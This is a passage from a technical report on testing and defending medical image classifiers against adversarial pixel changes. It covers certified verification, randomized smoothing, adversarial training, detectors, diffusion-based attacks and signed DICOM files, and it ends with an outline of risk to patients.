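*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026) added another way to split the problem. Its program can start with all sets of five pixels together. If the bound is too loose, the program creates one case for each of the 784 pixels, in which that pixel must be among the five. When the attacker has to include a pixel with little effect on the score, only four choices remain, so the bound for that case is tighter. One successful check then covers all 15.5 billion sets that include that pixel. If the check fails, the program fixes a second pixel, and so on. This strategy of dividing a problem and discarding the parts already settled is called branch and bound. Before it starts, the program tries a sample of cases to estimate whether fixing pixels or using a covering design will be faster.

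### How far exact proofs reach

On fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, FocusBranch proved 87.2% of candidate images safe from five-pixel changes, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier method, CoVerD with the tighter bounds. On convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the figures were 85.9% and 61.4%. Candidate images are those that the networks classified correctly and that an attack had not already broken. The table adds up the results for each type of network and includes the broken images.

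| Five-pixel budget | Six fully connected networks | Five convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Initially correct images | 598 | 460 |
| Broken by an attack | 177 (30%) | 141 (31%) |
| Proved safe by FocusBranch | 367 (61%) | 274 (60%) |
| Neither | 54 (9%) | 45 (10%) |
| Range for the worst-case error rate | 30% to 39% | 31% to 40% |

With the earlier method, the upper limits on the worst-case error rate would have been 70% and 57%. For one of the fully connected networks, the attack caused errors on 43 of 100 images and FocusBranch proved 52 safe, so the worst-case error rate is between 43% and 48%.

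These networks were easier to verify than a typical diagnostic network would be. Five of the six fully connected networks were trained to resist few-pixel changes. On the sixth, FocusBranch proved only 69.1% of the candidates. The networks in the table had at most 4,504 units, whereas a ResNet-50 has millions. Deng and colleagues tested one network with 34,688 units, but only on ten images and with at most three pixels changed. Each successful proof took an average of 13 minutes on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

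The success rate also falls quickly as the budget grows. Across all the networks tested at each budget, FocusBranch proved 99.8% of candidates at three pixels, 98.8% at four, 86.6% at five and 56.8% at six.

Larger images are also harder to check. In a 224 by 224 image, there are about 2.65 × 10²¹ ways to choose five pixels, roughly a billion times as many as in a 28 by 28 image. If each check covered every choice of five pixels from a set of 50, and no choice was checked twice, a program running 1,000 checks a second would need about 40,000 years for one image. Fixing pixels one at a time could reduce the time, but only if the bounds were tight enough to settle most cases early.

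CoVerD and FocusBranch were tested on handwritten digits, clothing and 32-by-32-pixel photographs, not on medical images. The standard MedMNIST images measure 28 by 28 pixels, so they would be a natural first medical test, but a proof about such a small image would not apply to a full-size X-ray. For a single greyscale pixel at 224 by 224, the exhaustive search described earlier gives an exact answer. For five pixels on an ordinary full-size diagnostic network, a tester will probably be able to report only the lower limit from attacks.

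### Hiding most of the pixels

Another approach changes the classifier into one that is easier to certify. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a method that keeps a random selection of pixels, hides the rest and runs the network on the result. The method repeats this thousands of times with different selections and returns the most common diagnosis. The network needs training on such images, with hidden pixels marked as missing to distinguish them from black ones.

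Suppose the image has d pixels, each selection keeps k of them, and an attacker alters ρ. A vote can change only if the selection includes at least one altered pixel. The probability of that is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

The lower term in the fraction counts all possible selections, and the upper term counts those that avoid every altered pixel. If the selection keeps 2,000 of 50,176 pixels and the attacker alters five, then

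$$\Delta \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2{,}000}{50{,}176}\right)^5 \approx 0.184$$

The attack can therefore lower the winning diagnosis's probability by at most 0.184, whichever five pixels it alters and whatever shades it gives them. If the probability started above 0.684, it stays above one half and the diagnosis still wins. With several diagnoses, a lead over the runner-up of more than 0.368, twice the maximum drop, is also enough, so probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 would qualify.

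The tester must estimate these probabilities from a sample. If 7,000 of 10,000 votes are for a collapsed lung, the true probability is at least about 0.692, with 95% confidence. That is high enough to certify the diagnosis against five altered pixels but not six, which would require a probability of 0.717.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on 400 ImageNet photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels. The table compares their results with the highest certificate the formula allows, which requires almost every vote to agree.

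| Pixels kept | Accuracy without an attack | Highest possible certificate | Median certificate among certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.75% | 69 pixels | 63 pixels |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 34 pixels | 33 pixels |
| 2,000 | 62.5% | 17 pixels | 16 pixels |

Many photographs received certificates close to the highest possible, but accuracy fell considerably. For comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Each certificate took 11,000 runs of the network, or 11 seconds at 1,000 runs a second.

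The loss of accuracy could be worse in medicine, where a finding may be very small. If a lesion covers 50 pixels and each selection keeps 2,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels, only two pixels of the lesion remain visible on average, and none remain visible in 13% of selections. A hospital would need to measure how often the voting classifier misses small lesions before considering it. The certificate applies only to the voting classifier, not to the original network.

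*Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proved that nobody can certify more pixels for the top answer using the voting probabilities alone, so a better certificate would need information about how the network works. The paper also extended the method to the top few answers. For 69.2% of ImageNet photographs, the correct label was certain to stay among the top three after any five-pixel change. This guarantee could help a radiologist who receives a list of possible diseases, but it is useless for a classifier with only two possible answers.

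### Adding noise to the whole image

Gaussian smoothing also takes a vote, but it adds random noise to every pixel instead of hiding most of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning diagnosis cannot change within a distance R of the image, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

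Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the winning diagnosis and p_B that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes (the L2 distance), on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

With noise of 0.25, a probability of 0.9 for the winner and 0.1 for the runner-up, the radius is

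$$\frac{0.25}{2}(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32$$

Turning one black pixel white is a change of distance 1, so this certificate does not cover every one-pixel attack. It covers a change of up to about 82 grey levels to one pixel. If the attacker may change every pixel of a 224 by 224 image, it covers only about a third of a grey level per pixel.

The formula assumes the least robust network that could have produced those votes. In that network, the boundary between the two diagnoses is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. A probability of 0.9 puts the image 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, which is a distance of 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32. Moving the image that far makes the vote a tie.

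Reaching a radius of 1 with the same noise would require a winning probability of at least 0.99997. To establish that with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 95,000 noisy copies, all given the same diagnosis. Doubling the noise to 0.5 lowers the required probability to 0.977 but makes each copy harder to classify. When Cohen and colleagues used this level of noise on ImageNet photographs, accuracy without an attack was 57%, and 37% of photographs had a correct label with a certified radius of 1. Only 19% had a correct label certified at a radius of 2. Changing five greyscale pixels from black to white is a distance of about 2.24, which is beyond both radii.

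Randomised ablation is much better suited to few-pixel attacks than Gaussian certificates are. Jia and colleagues converted an earlier Gaussian certificate into a pixel count and compared it with ablation. Ablation guaranteed that the correct label would be in the top three after any five-pixel change for 69.2% of photographs, compared with only 9.0% for the Gaussian certificate.

*Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes PromptSmooth, which applies Gaussian smoothing to medical images. It adjusts the text prompt of a medical vision-language model so that the model stays accurate on noisy images. This takes much less computing than retraining the model, but the certificates still cover only changes within a limited total distance, so they have the same weakness against few-pixel attacks.

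### Certifying confidence

An attack can also make a classifier too confident without changing its diagnosis. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, published a method in October 2026 that aims to limit how far an attack can upset this match in medical classifiers. They group images into bands by confidence and calculate an upper limit for each band:

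$$\text{gap under attack} \leq \text{measured gap} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}} + L \times R$$

The gap is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The square-root term allows for sampling error, where m is the number of images in the band and α is the permitted chance of error. L is the steepest rate at which confidence changes with distance, and R is the attack's distance limit. With a measured gap of 5 percentage points, 200 images, α of 5%, L of 1 and R of 0.1, the upper limit is about 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 points.

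The team tested the method on 11 MedMNIST collections with R set to 0.1, which would let one greyscale pixel change by about 25 grey levels. For vision transformers, the limit held for 90 to 99% of bands on the eight collections where the test images resembled the training images, while the alternatives held for less than half. But the limit was often 30 to 50 points away from the measured gap, which is too loose to help a doctor decide how far to trust a confidence score. It held less often on the other three collections, where the test images differed from the training images.

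The method is not a strict proof, although the team uses the word "certified". It measures how steeply confidence changes at the original image and assumes that the slope is no steeper nearby. It also treats any loss of accuracy under attack as sampling error, although an attacker chooses changes deliberately. As Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge, the method does not guarantee the diagnosis either, so its results cannot lower the upper limit on the worst-case error rate.

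### Cheaper guarantees that hold on average

Smoothing takes a lot of computation because the network must run thousands of times on each image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) proposed replacing the certification step with a quick test that needs only one run. A simple version approves an image if the network's confidence is above a threshold. The tester sets the threshold using a separate set of unlabelled images, with a safety margin for attacks, so that false approvals stay below a chosen average rate. A false approval occurs when the test accepts an image whose diagnosis an attack has changed.

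In a test on ImageNet photographs with noise of 0.5, a radius of 0.14 and a 5% limit on false approvals, the full method certified 70.06% of photographs using 2,000 runs each, including those needed to choose the label. The quick test approved 56.11% using 51 runs each, and 2.29% of its decisions were wrong. Using the full method only on photographs that the quick test rejected raised the share accepted to 72.35%, with an average of 829 runs per photograph.

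This guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future images, not for each one. With a 5% limit, the quick test could wrongly approve 50 of 1,000 X-rays. If 50 of the 1,000 came from patients with a collapsed lung, those could be the 50 wrongly approved without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that future images, before any attack, come from the same population as those used to set the threshold, which may no longer be true after a hospital buys a new scanner. The quick test could help decide which X-rays need a full check, but a tester should not count its approvals as certificates.

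### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate proves that a diagnosis is stable, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every X-ray "no finding" would receive a certificate for every patient. An image that someone has already altered can also receive a certificate, so a certificate does not show that the image is genuine.

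This objection matters less when a tester uses labelled images to estimate an error rate. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the objection depends on not knowing the correct answer. The tester knows it from the labels, and so can count only images that are both certified and correctly diagnosed.

A certificate also gives some assurance about a new patient's X-ray, which may have been altered before the classifier received it. Suppose the diagnosis is certified against any change of up to five pixels. If an attacker altered at most five, the classifier would have given the original X-ray the same diagnosis, because the original is within five pixels of the altered one. The diagnosis may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the attack, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker altered more than five pixels.

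A more serious problem is that the attacker chooses the budget, and can shift every pixel slightly or rotate the image if five-pixel changes fail. Certificates for several budgets would cover more of these changes but could not cover every possible one. The tester should at least check that the certificate matches the threat statement. In the earlier example, the contractor may alter five pixels in the network's input, and a five-pixel certificate covers exactly that. But if the resizing software blends neighbouring blocks instead of averaging each one separately, a single altered pixel in the archive could affect several input pixels, and the certificate would have to cover all of them.

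Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can see certificates learns where not to search, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. They agree that partial protection is better than none, but expect the false sense of security to outweigh the benefit. They do not measure how users respond to certificates. Precise wording would reduce the risk. Instead of "robust to attack", a tester could write "for 40% of correctly read test X-rays, no change to five input pixels can alter the diagnosis", which states the budget and makes clear that the other 60% have no guarantee. The tester should also name the version of the classifier, since Le and Cao found that the certified share can vary widely between training runs.

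## Testing whether a defence works

A defence is anything meant to keep a diagnosis correct after someone alters the image, such as a different way of training the classifier, a filter applied to images before classification, or a detector that flags suspicious scans. Developers usually show that attacks succeed less often once they add their defence. This may be because the classifier has become more robust or because the attack is no longer suited to it.

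### Designing the comparison

The tester should use the same images and the same budget with and without the defence, and report clean accuracy beside robust accuracy. The attack on the defended classifier should be adaptive, which means that the attacker knows the defence and plans around it. The tester should also try at least one kind of attack that the developers did not have in mind. Suppose a defence against few-pixel attacks gives these results on 200 X-rays:

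| Test | Correct without the defence | Correct with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 180 (90%) | 172 (86%) |
| Few-pixel changes made for the undefended classifier | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
| Few-pixel changes made for the classifier under test | 120 (60%) | 126 (63%) |
| Whole-image changes made for the classifier under test | 20 (10%) | 18 (9%) |

Reusing the old altered images suggests a gain of 20 percentage points, but that only tests whether they transfer to the new classifier. Against an attacker who adapts, the gain is 3 points, and the defence costs 4 points when nobody attacks. If every error counts equally, the defence produces more correct diagnoses only when attackers alter more than this share of all X-rays:

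$$\frac{\text{loss without an attack}}{\text{loss without an attack} + \text{gain under attack}} = \frac{4}{4+3} \approx 57\%$$

A hospital might still want the defence if deliberate errors do more harm than ordinary ones, but it should know the price.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested five published defences this way in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*. They first repeated each original attack to check that their copy of the defence worked, then designed a new attack with the same limit on pixel changes. The table gives the accuracy in their classification tests. Where the defence includes a detector, catching an altered image counts as correct.

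| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, defence | Adaptive attack, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual features | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 0% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble of networks | Lung CT | 84.7% | 0% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in noise remover | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 30.1% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra layers in the network | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 62.3% | 50% | 22.9% |
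| Detector with adversarial training | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Detector with adversarial training | Retinal scans | 99% | 0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The new attacks were fairly simple. The main tactic was to add the defence to the loss, so that following the gradient would fool the classifier and the defence together. When the defence's formula made the gradient unstable, the team replaced it with a simpler one, and the resulting images still fooled the real defence. They also took smaller steps and restarted failed searches. The noise remover's developers had claimed protection only against attackers with limited knowledge, so the team attacked substitute networks with the same defence and used the resulting images against the original.

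Levy and colleagues conclude that none of the five defences provides any security. The first three rows of the table support that conclusion, but the detector with adversarial training still did better than the undefended network, which got nothing right under a weaker attack. The result for the extra layers is harder to interpret because the table has no figure for the undefended network under the new attack. The team also had to use different networks for the ensemble and the extra layers, since the original designs did poorly on the available images.

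### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the classifier on altered images with their correct labels. In its standard form, it looks for the network weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta \in \text{budget}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is an attack that finds, for each training image, the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. The two steps alternate, so a new attack on the updated network follows each small update. In practice, a search such as PGD approximates the true maximum, and training makes the network resistant only to the changes that the search finds.

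Mouton and colleagues trained networks this way on their five collections of small medical images. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four whole-image attacks, at a limit of four grey levels. The figures are balanced accuracies.

| Images | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
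| Abdominal CT | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

This is a large improvement over ordinary networks, which scored almost zero at that limit, although guessing would give 50% on the pneumonia and breast tasks. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered tissue images by about 12 points from the 88.55% scored by the team's ordinary network. By the formula above, the adversarially trained network gives more correct answers only if attackers alter at least 18% of the images.

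*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) also notes that these methods usually reduce performance on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks for everyday photographs with ordinary networks of the same design, and still found that the robust ones were substantially less accurate on clean images.

In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025), adversarial training cut the success of attacks by 58% but took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. Running a 20-step attack on every training image would take far longer, because each step needs its own forward and backward pass.

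#### Training against few-pixel attacks

A network trained on one kind of attack can overfit to it, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns. In Zhong and Liu's tests, the network trained against small changes across the whole image kept only 4.9% accuracy when an attacker could change 20 pixels. Protecting against few-pixel attacks therefore requires training on them, and that training is unusually unstable.

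Suppose altering pixel A raises the loss by 0.50 and altering pixel B raises it by 0.49. The attack picks A, and training makes the network slightly less sensitive there. Altering B now raises the loss more, so the attack switches to B and the next update moves the weights in a quite different direction. Whole-image attacks don't jump like this, because after a slight change in the weights they usually still shift most pixels in the same direction as before.

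Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, measured the effect by comparing the training gradients produced by a quick one-step attack and a thorough attack. The distance between the gradients was 15.8 for attacks limited to a single pixel and 0.00067 for whole-image attacks.

The instability can make the defence fail without any warning during training. One network, trained with a one-step few-pixel attack, correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered photographs and 90.4% of photographs altered by that attack, but none under Sparse-AutoAttack. The one-step attack had selected poor positions, and the network had learned to handle only those. Accuracy never fell below 69% when the changes were scaled down, so that test did not reveal the weakness either.

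Zhong and colleagues' remedy is to smooth the loss in two ways. One is to mix in the loss on the unaltered image:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(x) + \alpha \max_{\delta \in \text{budget}} L(x+\delta)$$

The unaltered image stays the same when the worst pixel changes, so a smaller α makes the jumps smaller, but it also gives attacks less weight in training. The other method is to replace hard labels with soft ones based on the network's own predictions. For example, "100% collapsed lung" might become "92% collapsed lung, 8% no finding". With one-step training, mixing the losses alone gave a robust accuracy of only 2.6%, and soft labels alone gave 29.3%. Combining both methods and adding random noise to the training images gave 63.0%.

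The table compares the networks on small everyday photographs, using a budget of 20 pixels. For Sparse-PGD, it gives the lower of the two versions' results.

| Training | No attack | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step, no smoothing | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| 20-step, smoothing | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
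| One-step, smoothing | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% | 50 min |

All three networks were trained against Sparse-PGD. A tester who used only that attack would rank the unsmoothed network first, although it is by far the weakest. The same thing happened with traffic signs when the attacks could change up to 12 pixels: a network without smoothing scored 96.0% or more under Sparse-PGD but 43.2% under Sparse-RS.

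Results varied little between training runs. Over three random seeds, the one-step method averaged 63.0% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which gives a 95% prediction interval for a fourth run of about 59.5% to 66.5%. The method is less reliably close to 20-step training. On traffic signs, its best network was about 10 points behind the best 20-step one. None of these experiments used medical images, and a developer who wants the same protection for a diagnostic classifier would have to train and test it from scratch.

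### Filtering the image

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 by 3 square around it. Suppose an attacker turns one pixel white in a grey area, so that the nine values are 98, 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 105, 107 and 255. The filter replaces the white pixel with the middle value, 103, so it seems an ideal defence against one-pixel attacks.

The filter is much less useful against five pixels. If the attacker arranges five white pixels in a plus sign, they make up five of the nine values in the 3×3 square around the centre, so the median is white and the centre pixel stays white. The way to test the defence is to run Sparse-RS, a black-box search, on the filter and classifier together, because it can find such arrangements without prior knowledge of them.

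A filter's effect also depends on where it is applied. The contractor in the earlier threat statement must whiten a 10 by 10 block of stored pixels to change one input pixel. A 3 by 3 filter on the stored X-ray removes only the four corners of that block, leaving 96% of the change. The same filter on the network's input completely removes an isolated change.

Signs of disease can also look like isolated bright pixels. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks on mammograms and can be an early sign of breast cancer. If each pixel covers 0.1 mm, a deposit 0.2 mm across fills about four pixels. The filter keeps a pixel bright only if at least five of the nine pixels in the 3 by 3 square around it are bright, so it erases this deposit. A deposit 0.3 mm across loses only its corners. On a mammogram that software has already shrunk, the filter would erase larger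 deposits too.

These calculations assume idealised specks. Before using a filter, a hospital should run the classifier on filtered and unfiltered versions of scans with confirmed small findings, and count how many findings it misses in each set. If such scans are rare, the extra misses may barely lower overall clean accuracy.

Developers often combine filters with other defences. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* used adversarial training with JPEG compression, median filtering and noise removal inside the network, and reports that the combination blocked 72% of altered inputs. This result does not show how much the median filter contributed. It also reports that the model kept 89% of its original clean accuracy, "just a 3% drop". These figures are consistent only if 89% is the accuracy itself, down from about 92%.

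### Detecting altered images

A detector flags images that appear to have been manipulated and leaves the classifier unchanged. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on medical images were surprisingly easy to detect. They trained simple detectors on the features in the network's later layers, which are the numbers it calculates just before it produces a diagnosis. One detector, which measures how close an image's features are to those of unaltered images, had an AUROC above 0.99 for four attacks on eye, chest and skin images. On everyday photographs, such detectors often scored below 0.80 against some of the same attacks.

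Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, explain why. In a two-way classifier, the gradient that an attack follows for feature i is

$$(1 - p)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

where p is the probability of the diagnosis the attacker wants, and the two weights connect the feature to each diagnosis. The weights are fixed and 1 − p is always positive, so every step pushes the feature the same way. After many steps, the features are far outside the normal range. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), the team extended the proof to classifiers with several diagnoses, where the same thing happens to some of the features.

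An attacker who knows this can avoid it. Yao and colleagues modelled the features of normal images with the target diagnosis as a set of clusters, then added a penalty to the attack for moving features away from the nearest cluster in any layer. The table shows how well five detectors separated altered from unaltered chest X-rays when each pixel could change by one grey level. The attack, a version of PGD without the random start, changed about 91% of the diagnoses.

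| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Neural network | 1.00 | 0.32 |

So an adaptive attack is no longer easy to detect. The property that makes medical features easy to push out of the normal range also makes them easy to push back in. The attack still worked fairly well when the attacker knew only the network's design. On eye images, with pixel changes limited to four grey levels, it changed 68.2% of diagnoses, down from 83.2% without the penalty, and the best of the five detectors had an AUROC of 0.78. Ma and colleagues had warned that better attacks might produce features that look normal.

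An AUROC of zero means the altered X-rays looked more normal to the detector than the real ones every time. Levy and colleagues' attack on their feature detector also drove its AUROC to zero. A defender could catch such images by flagging any that look too typical. But an attacker who learned of this rule could aim for an ordinary distance from the cluster instead, so the tester would have to run the attack again.

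In tests on lung CT, mammograms and MRI, *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* found that detection accuracy rose with the size of the pixel changes allowed, so the smallest changes were the hardest to detect. All of these detection results are for whole-image attacks, so they give little indication of how well a detector would work against an attack that alters only five pixels.

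Anyone who reports a detector's success should also give its false alarm rate. Levy and colleagues set their feature detector to flag 5% of unaltered scans, which would mean 50 needless checks for every 1,000 patients.

### Combining several networks

An ensemble averages the answers of several networks, in the hope that a change that fools one will not fool the rest. Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, tested this on scans of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Three networks judged 75 to 76% of unaltered scans correctly. FGSM lowered their accuracy to 39 to 46%, while a one-pixel attack lowered it only to 72 or 73%. An ensemble of networks that started from different random weights, with altered images added to the training set, was 82.3% accurate after FGSM and 81.4% accurate after the one-pixel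 attack.

Those scores are higher than the single networks achieved without any attack. The new system was therefore probably more accurate in general, and the rise from about 40% to 82% overstates the protection. The one-pixel result is even weaker evidence of protection, since that attack had lowered the single networks' scores by only about three points.

Levy and colleagues' adaptive attack, which left their rebuilt version of this ensemble with no correct answers, calculates the FGSM change for each of the N networks and averages them:

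$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_j(x, y)\big)$$

With three networks, a pixel moves by the full ε where all three agree on the direction and by a third of ε where they split two to one. The ensemble's complete failure suggests that the networks agreed on a large number of pixels. Starting networks from different random weights does not make them different enough to resist the attack, and this ensemble failed even though it also had adversarial training.

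### X-rays altered by an image generator

Every defence so far is designed for attacks that add a pattern to the pixels. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that instead redraws the whole X-ray with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. This attack has no pixel budget, so most defences were not built for it.

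The method compresses the X-ray into a short code, adds noise to the code, and has the generator remove the noise, guided by a text prompt. One word in the prompt is a made-up placeholder. The attack feeds the redrawn X-ray to the classifier and uses the gradient to adjust how the program converts the prompt into numbers, until the diagnosis changes. The generator and the classifier do not change. A penalty for differences from the original keeps the redrawn X-ray similar to it.

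The team attacked three kinds of classifier on two tasks: recognising atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and 15 diseases at once. They compared their method with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The table shows the AUROC.

| Task | Attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | None | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.678 |
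| | FGSM | 0.499 | 0.733 | 0.649 |
| | PGD | 0.453 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.450 | 0.689 | 0.534 |
| | Diffusion | 0.389 | 0.565 | 0.403 |
| 15 diseases | None | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| | FGSM | 0.523 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| | PGD | 0.564 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.508 |
| | Diffusion | 0.488 | 0.453 | 0.444 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every column. Its images also stayed closest to the originals, with an average structural similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.81 for PGD and 0.52 for FGSM.

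However, the attacks were not matched in strength. PGD did less damage than FGSM in three of the six columns, which should not happen with equal budgets and full access to the network. It also distorted the images far less, so it probably had a smaller budget or too few steps. The study does not state the limits. PGD barely affected the ResNet for atelectasis, whereas Ma and colleagues used it to reduce the AUROC of three medical classifiers to zero or almost zero with a change of one grey level. The experiment shows that redrawn X-rays can mislead classifiers, but not that redrawing works better than a well-run pixel attack.

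Redrawing each X-ray with a neutral prompt would be a useful control, because compressing and regenerating an image can lose fine detail. Some of the damage may come from that loss alone.

Pal and colleagues also asked a clinician to compare readings. The clinician's interpretation was unchanged for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease images. In the other 26.2% of the multi-disease images, the attack may have changed what the image shows, in which case a new answer from the classifier is not an error, or the clinician may have been inconsistent. Having the same clinician read some unaltered X-rays twice would help distinguish these explanations. The study does not report how many images the clinician read, so we can't calculate a confidence interval for either percentage. The team calls for more radiologists.

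The defence results match the EfficientNet for 15 diseases, which had an AUROC of 0.799 before any attack.

| Attack | No defence | Blurring (Gaussian smoothing) | JPEG compression | Adversarial training, 50% altered images | Adversarial training, 75% altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.5232 | 0.5360 | 0.5246 | 0.5681 | 0.5813 |
| PGD | 0.4959 | 0.5118 | 0.5329 | 0.5769 | 0.5985 |
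| Carlini-Wagner | 0.5080 | 0.5120 | 0.5247 | 0.5749 | 0.5991 |
| Diffusion | 0.4441 | 0.4578 | 0.4646 | 0.4937 | 0.5362 |

Blurring and compression made almost no difference. Adversarial training with 75% altered images helped most, but the AUROC of 0.5362 was still barely better than guessing. The team added a set of altered images made beforehand to the training data and retrained the network. This is weaker than min-max adversarial training, which generates new attacks against the network as it learns.

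The team also did not report two parts of the design set out earlier. It gave no AUROC for the defended classifiers on unaltered X-rays, so the effect of each defence on ordinary performance is unknown. It also did not say whether it reran the attacks on the retrained networks. If it reused the old images, an adaptive attack could push the result below 0.5362.

### Signing image files

A digital signature can reveal tampering regardless of how the attacker changed the pixels. The scanner uses a hash function to compute a short code from the image file, then encrypts the code with a private key that only the scanner holds. Anyone with the matching public key can decrypt the code and compare it with a fresh hash of the file. Changing a single pixel by one grey level changes the hash, so the check fails. Levy and colleagues point out that DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already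 has a field for signatures and that some scanners can create them.

The signature protects an image only from when it is signed until the signature is checked. The assumption in the table is that the scanner signs each image and the AI service checks the signature when the file arrives.

| Alteration | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned patch on a camera lens | No | The camera signs the altered picture |
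| Stuck detector element | No | The fault is in the image before signing |
| Contractor edits an X-ray in the archive | Yes | The hash no longer matches |
| Archive stores a file with part of the image missing | Yes | The hash no longer matches |
| Supplier's employee alters the prepared input | No | The change comes after the check |
| Dishonest clinic alters its own photographs, then signs them | No | The clinic holds the private key |

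Legitimate processing can also invalidate a signature. If the archive applies lossy compression or a radiographer crops the picture, the pixels change and the check fails. The hospital then has to keep the original file for checking or let the archive sign the new version. If the archive can sign, a contractor who controls it may be able to sign altered X-rays as well. The AI service must also refuse unsigned files, because otherwise an attacker can avoid the check by deleting the signature.

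Levy and colleagues recommend signatures, together with encrypted networks and regular updates, ahead of detectors and other defences inside the classifier. This is clearly right in the case of the archive contractor, because encryption does not stop someone with editing rights, but a signature exposes their edit whether they changed five pixels or redrew the whole lung. A tester can check this in an afternoon by changing one pixel in a signed test file, removing the signature from another, and sending both to the AI service, which should reject them.

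## Judging the risk to patients

A hospital that measures an attack success rate of 33% still doesn't know how many patients an attack would hurt. Five things have to happen before a pixel change harms anyone:

1. Someone attempts an attack, or a fault occurs.
2. The altered image reaches the classifier.
3. The classifier gives a wrong diagnosis.
4. The wrong diagnosis affects a decision about care.
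5. The patient is worse off as a result.

The probability of harm is the product of the five probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P_1 \times P_2 \times P_3 \times P_4 \times P_5$$

Robustness tests measure only P₃. A defence that lowers P₃ from 33% to 30% reduces the expected harm by about a tenth, whereas a second reader who corrects half of the remaining errors halves it without changing the classifier.

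### Probability for faults, exploitability for attacks

Medical device manufacturers usually manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. They typically rate each on a scale of a few levels and decide in advance which combinations are acceptable. For example, a manufacturer might accept a remote chance of a delayed appointment but not the same chance of a missed cancer.

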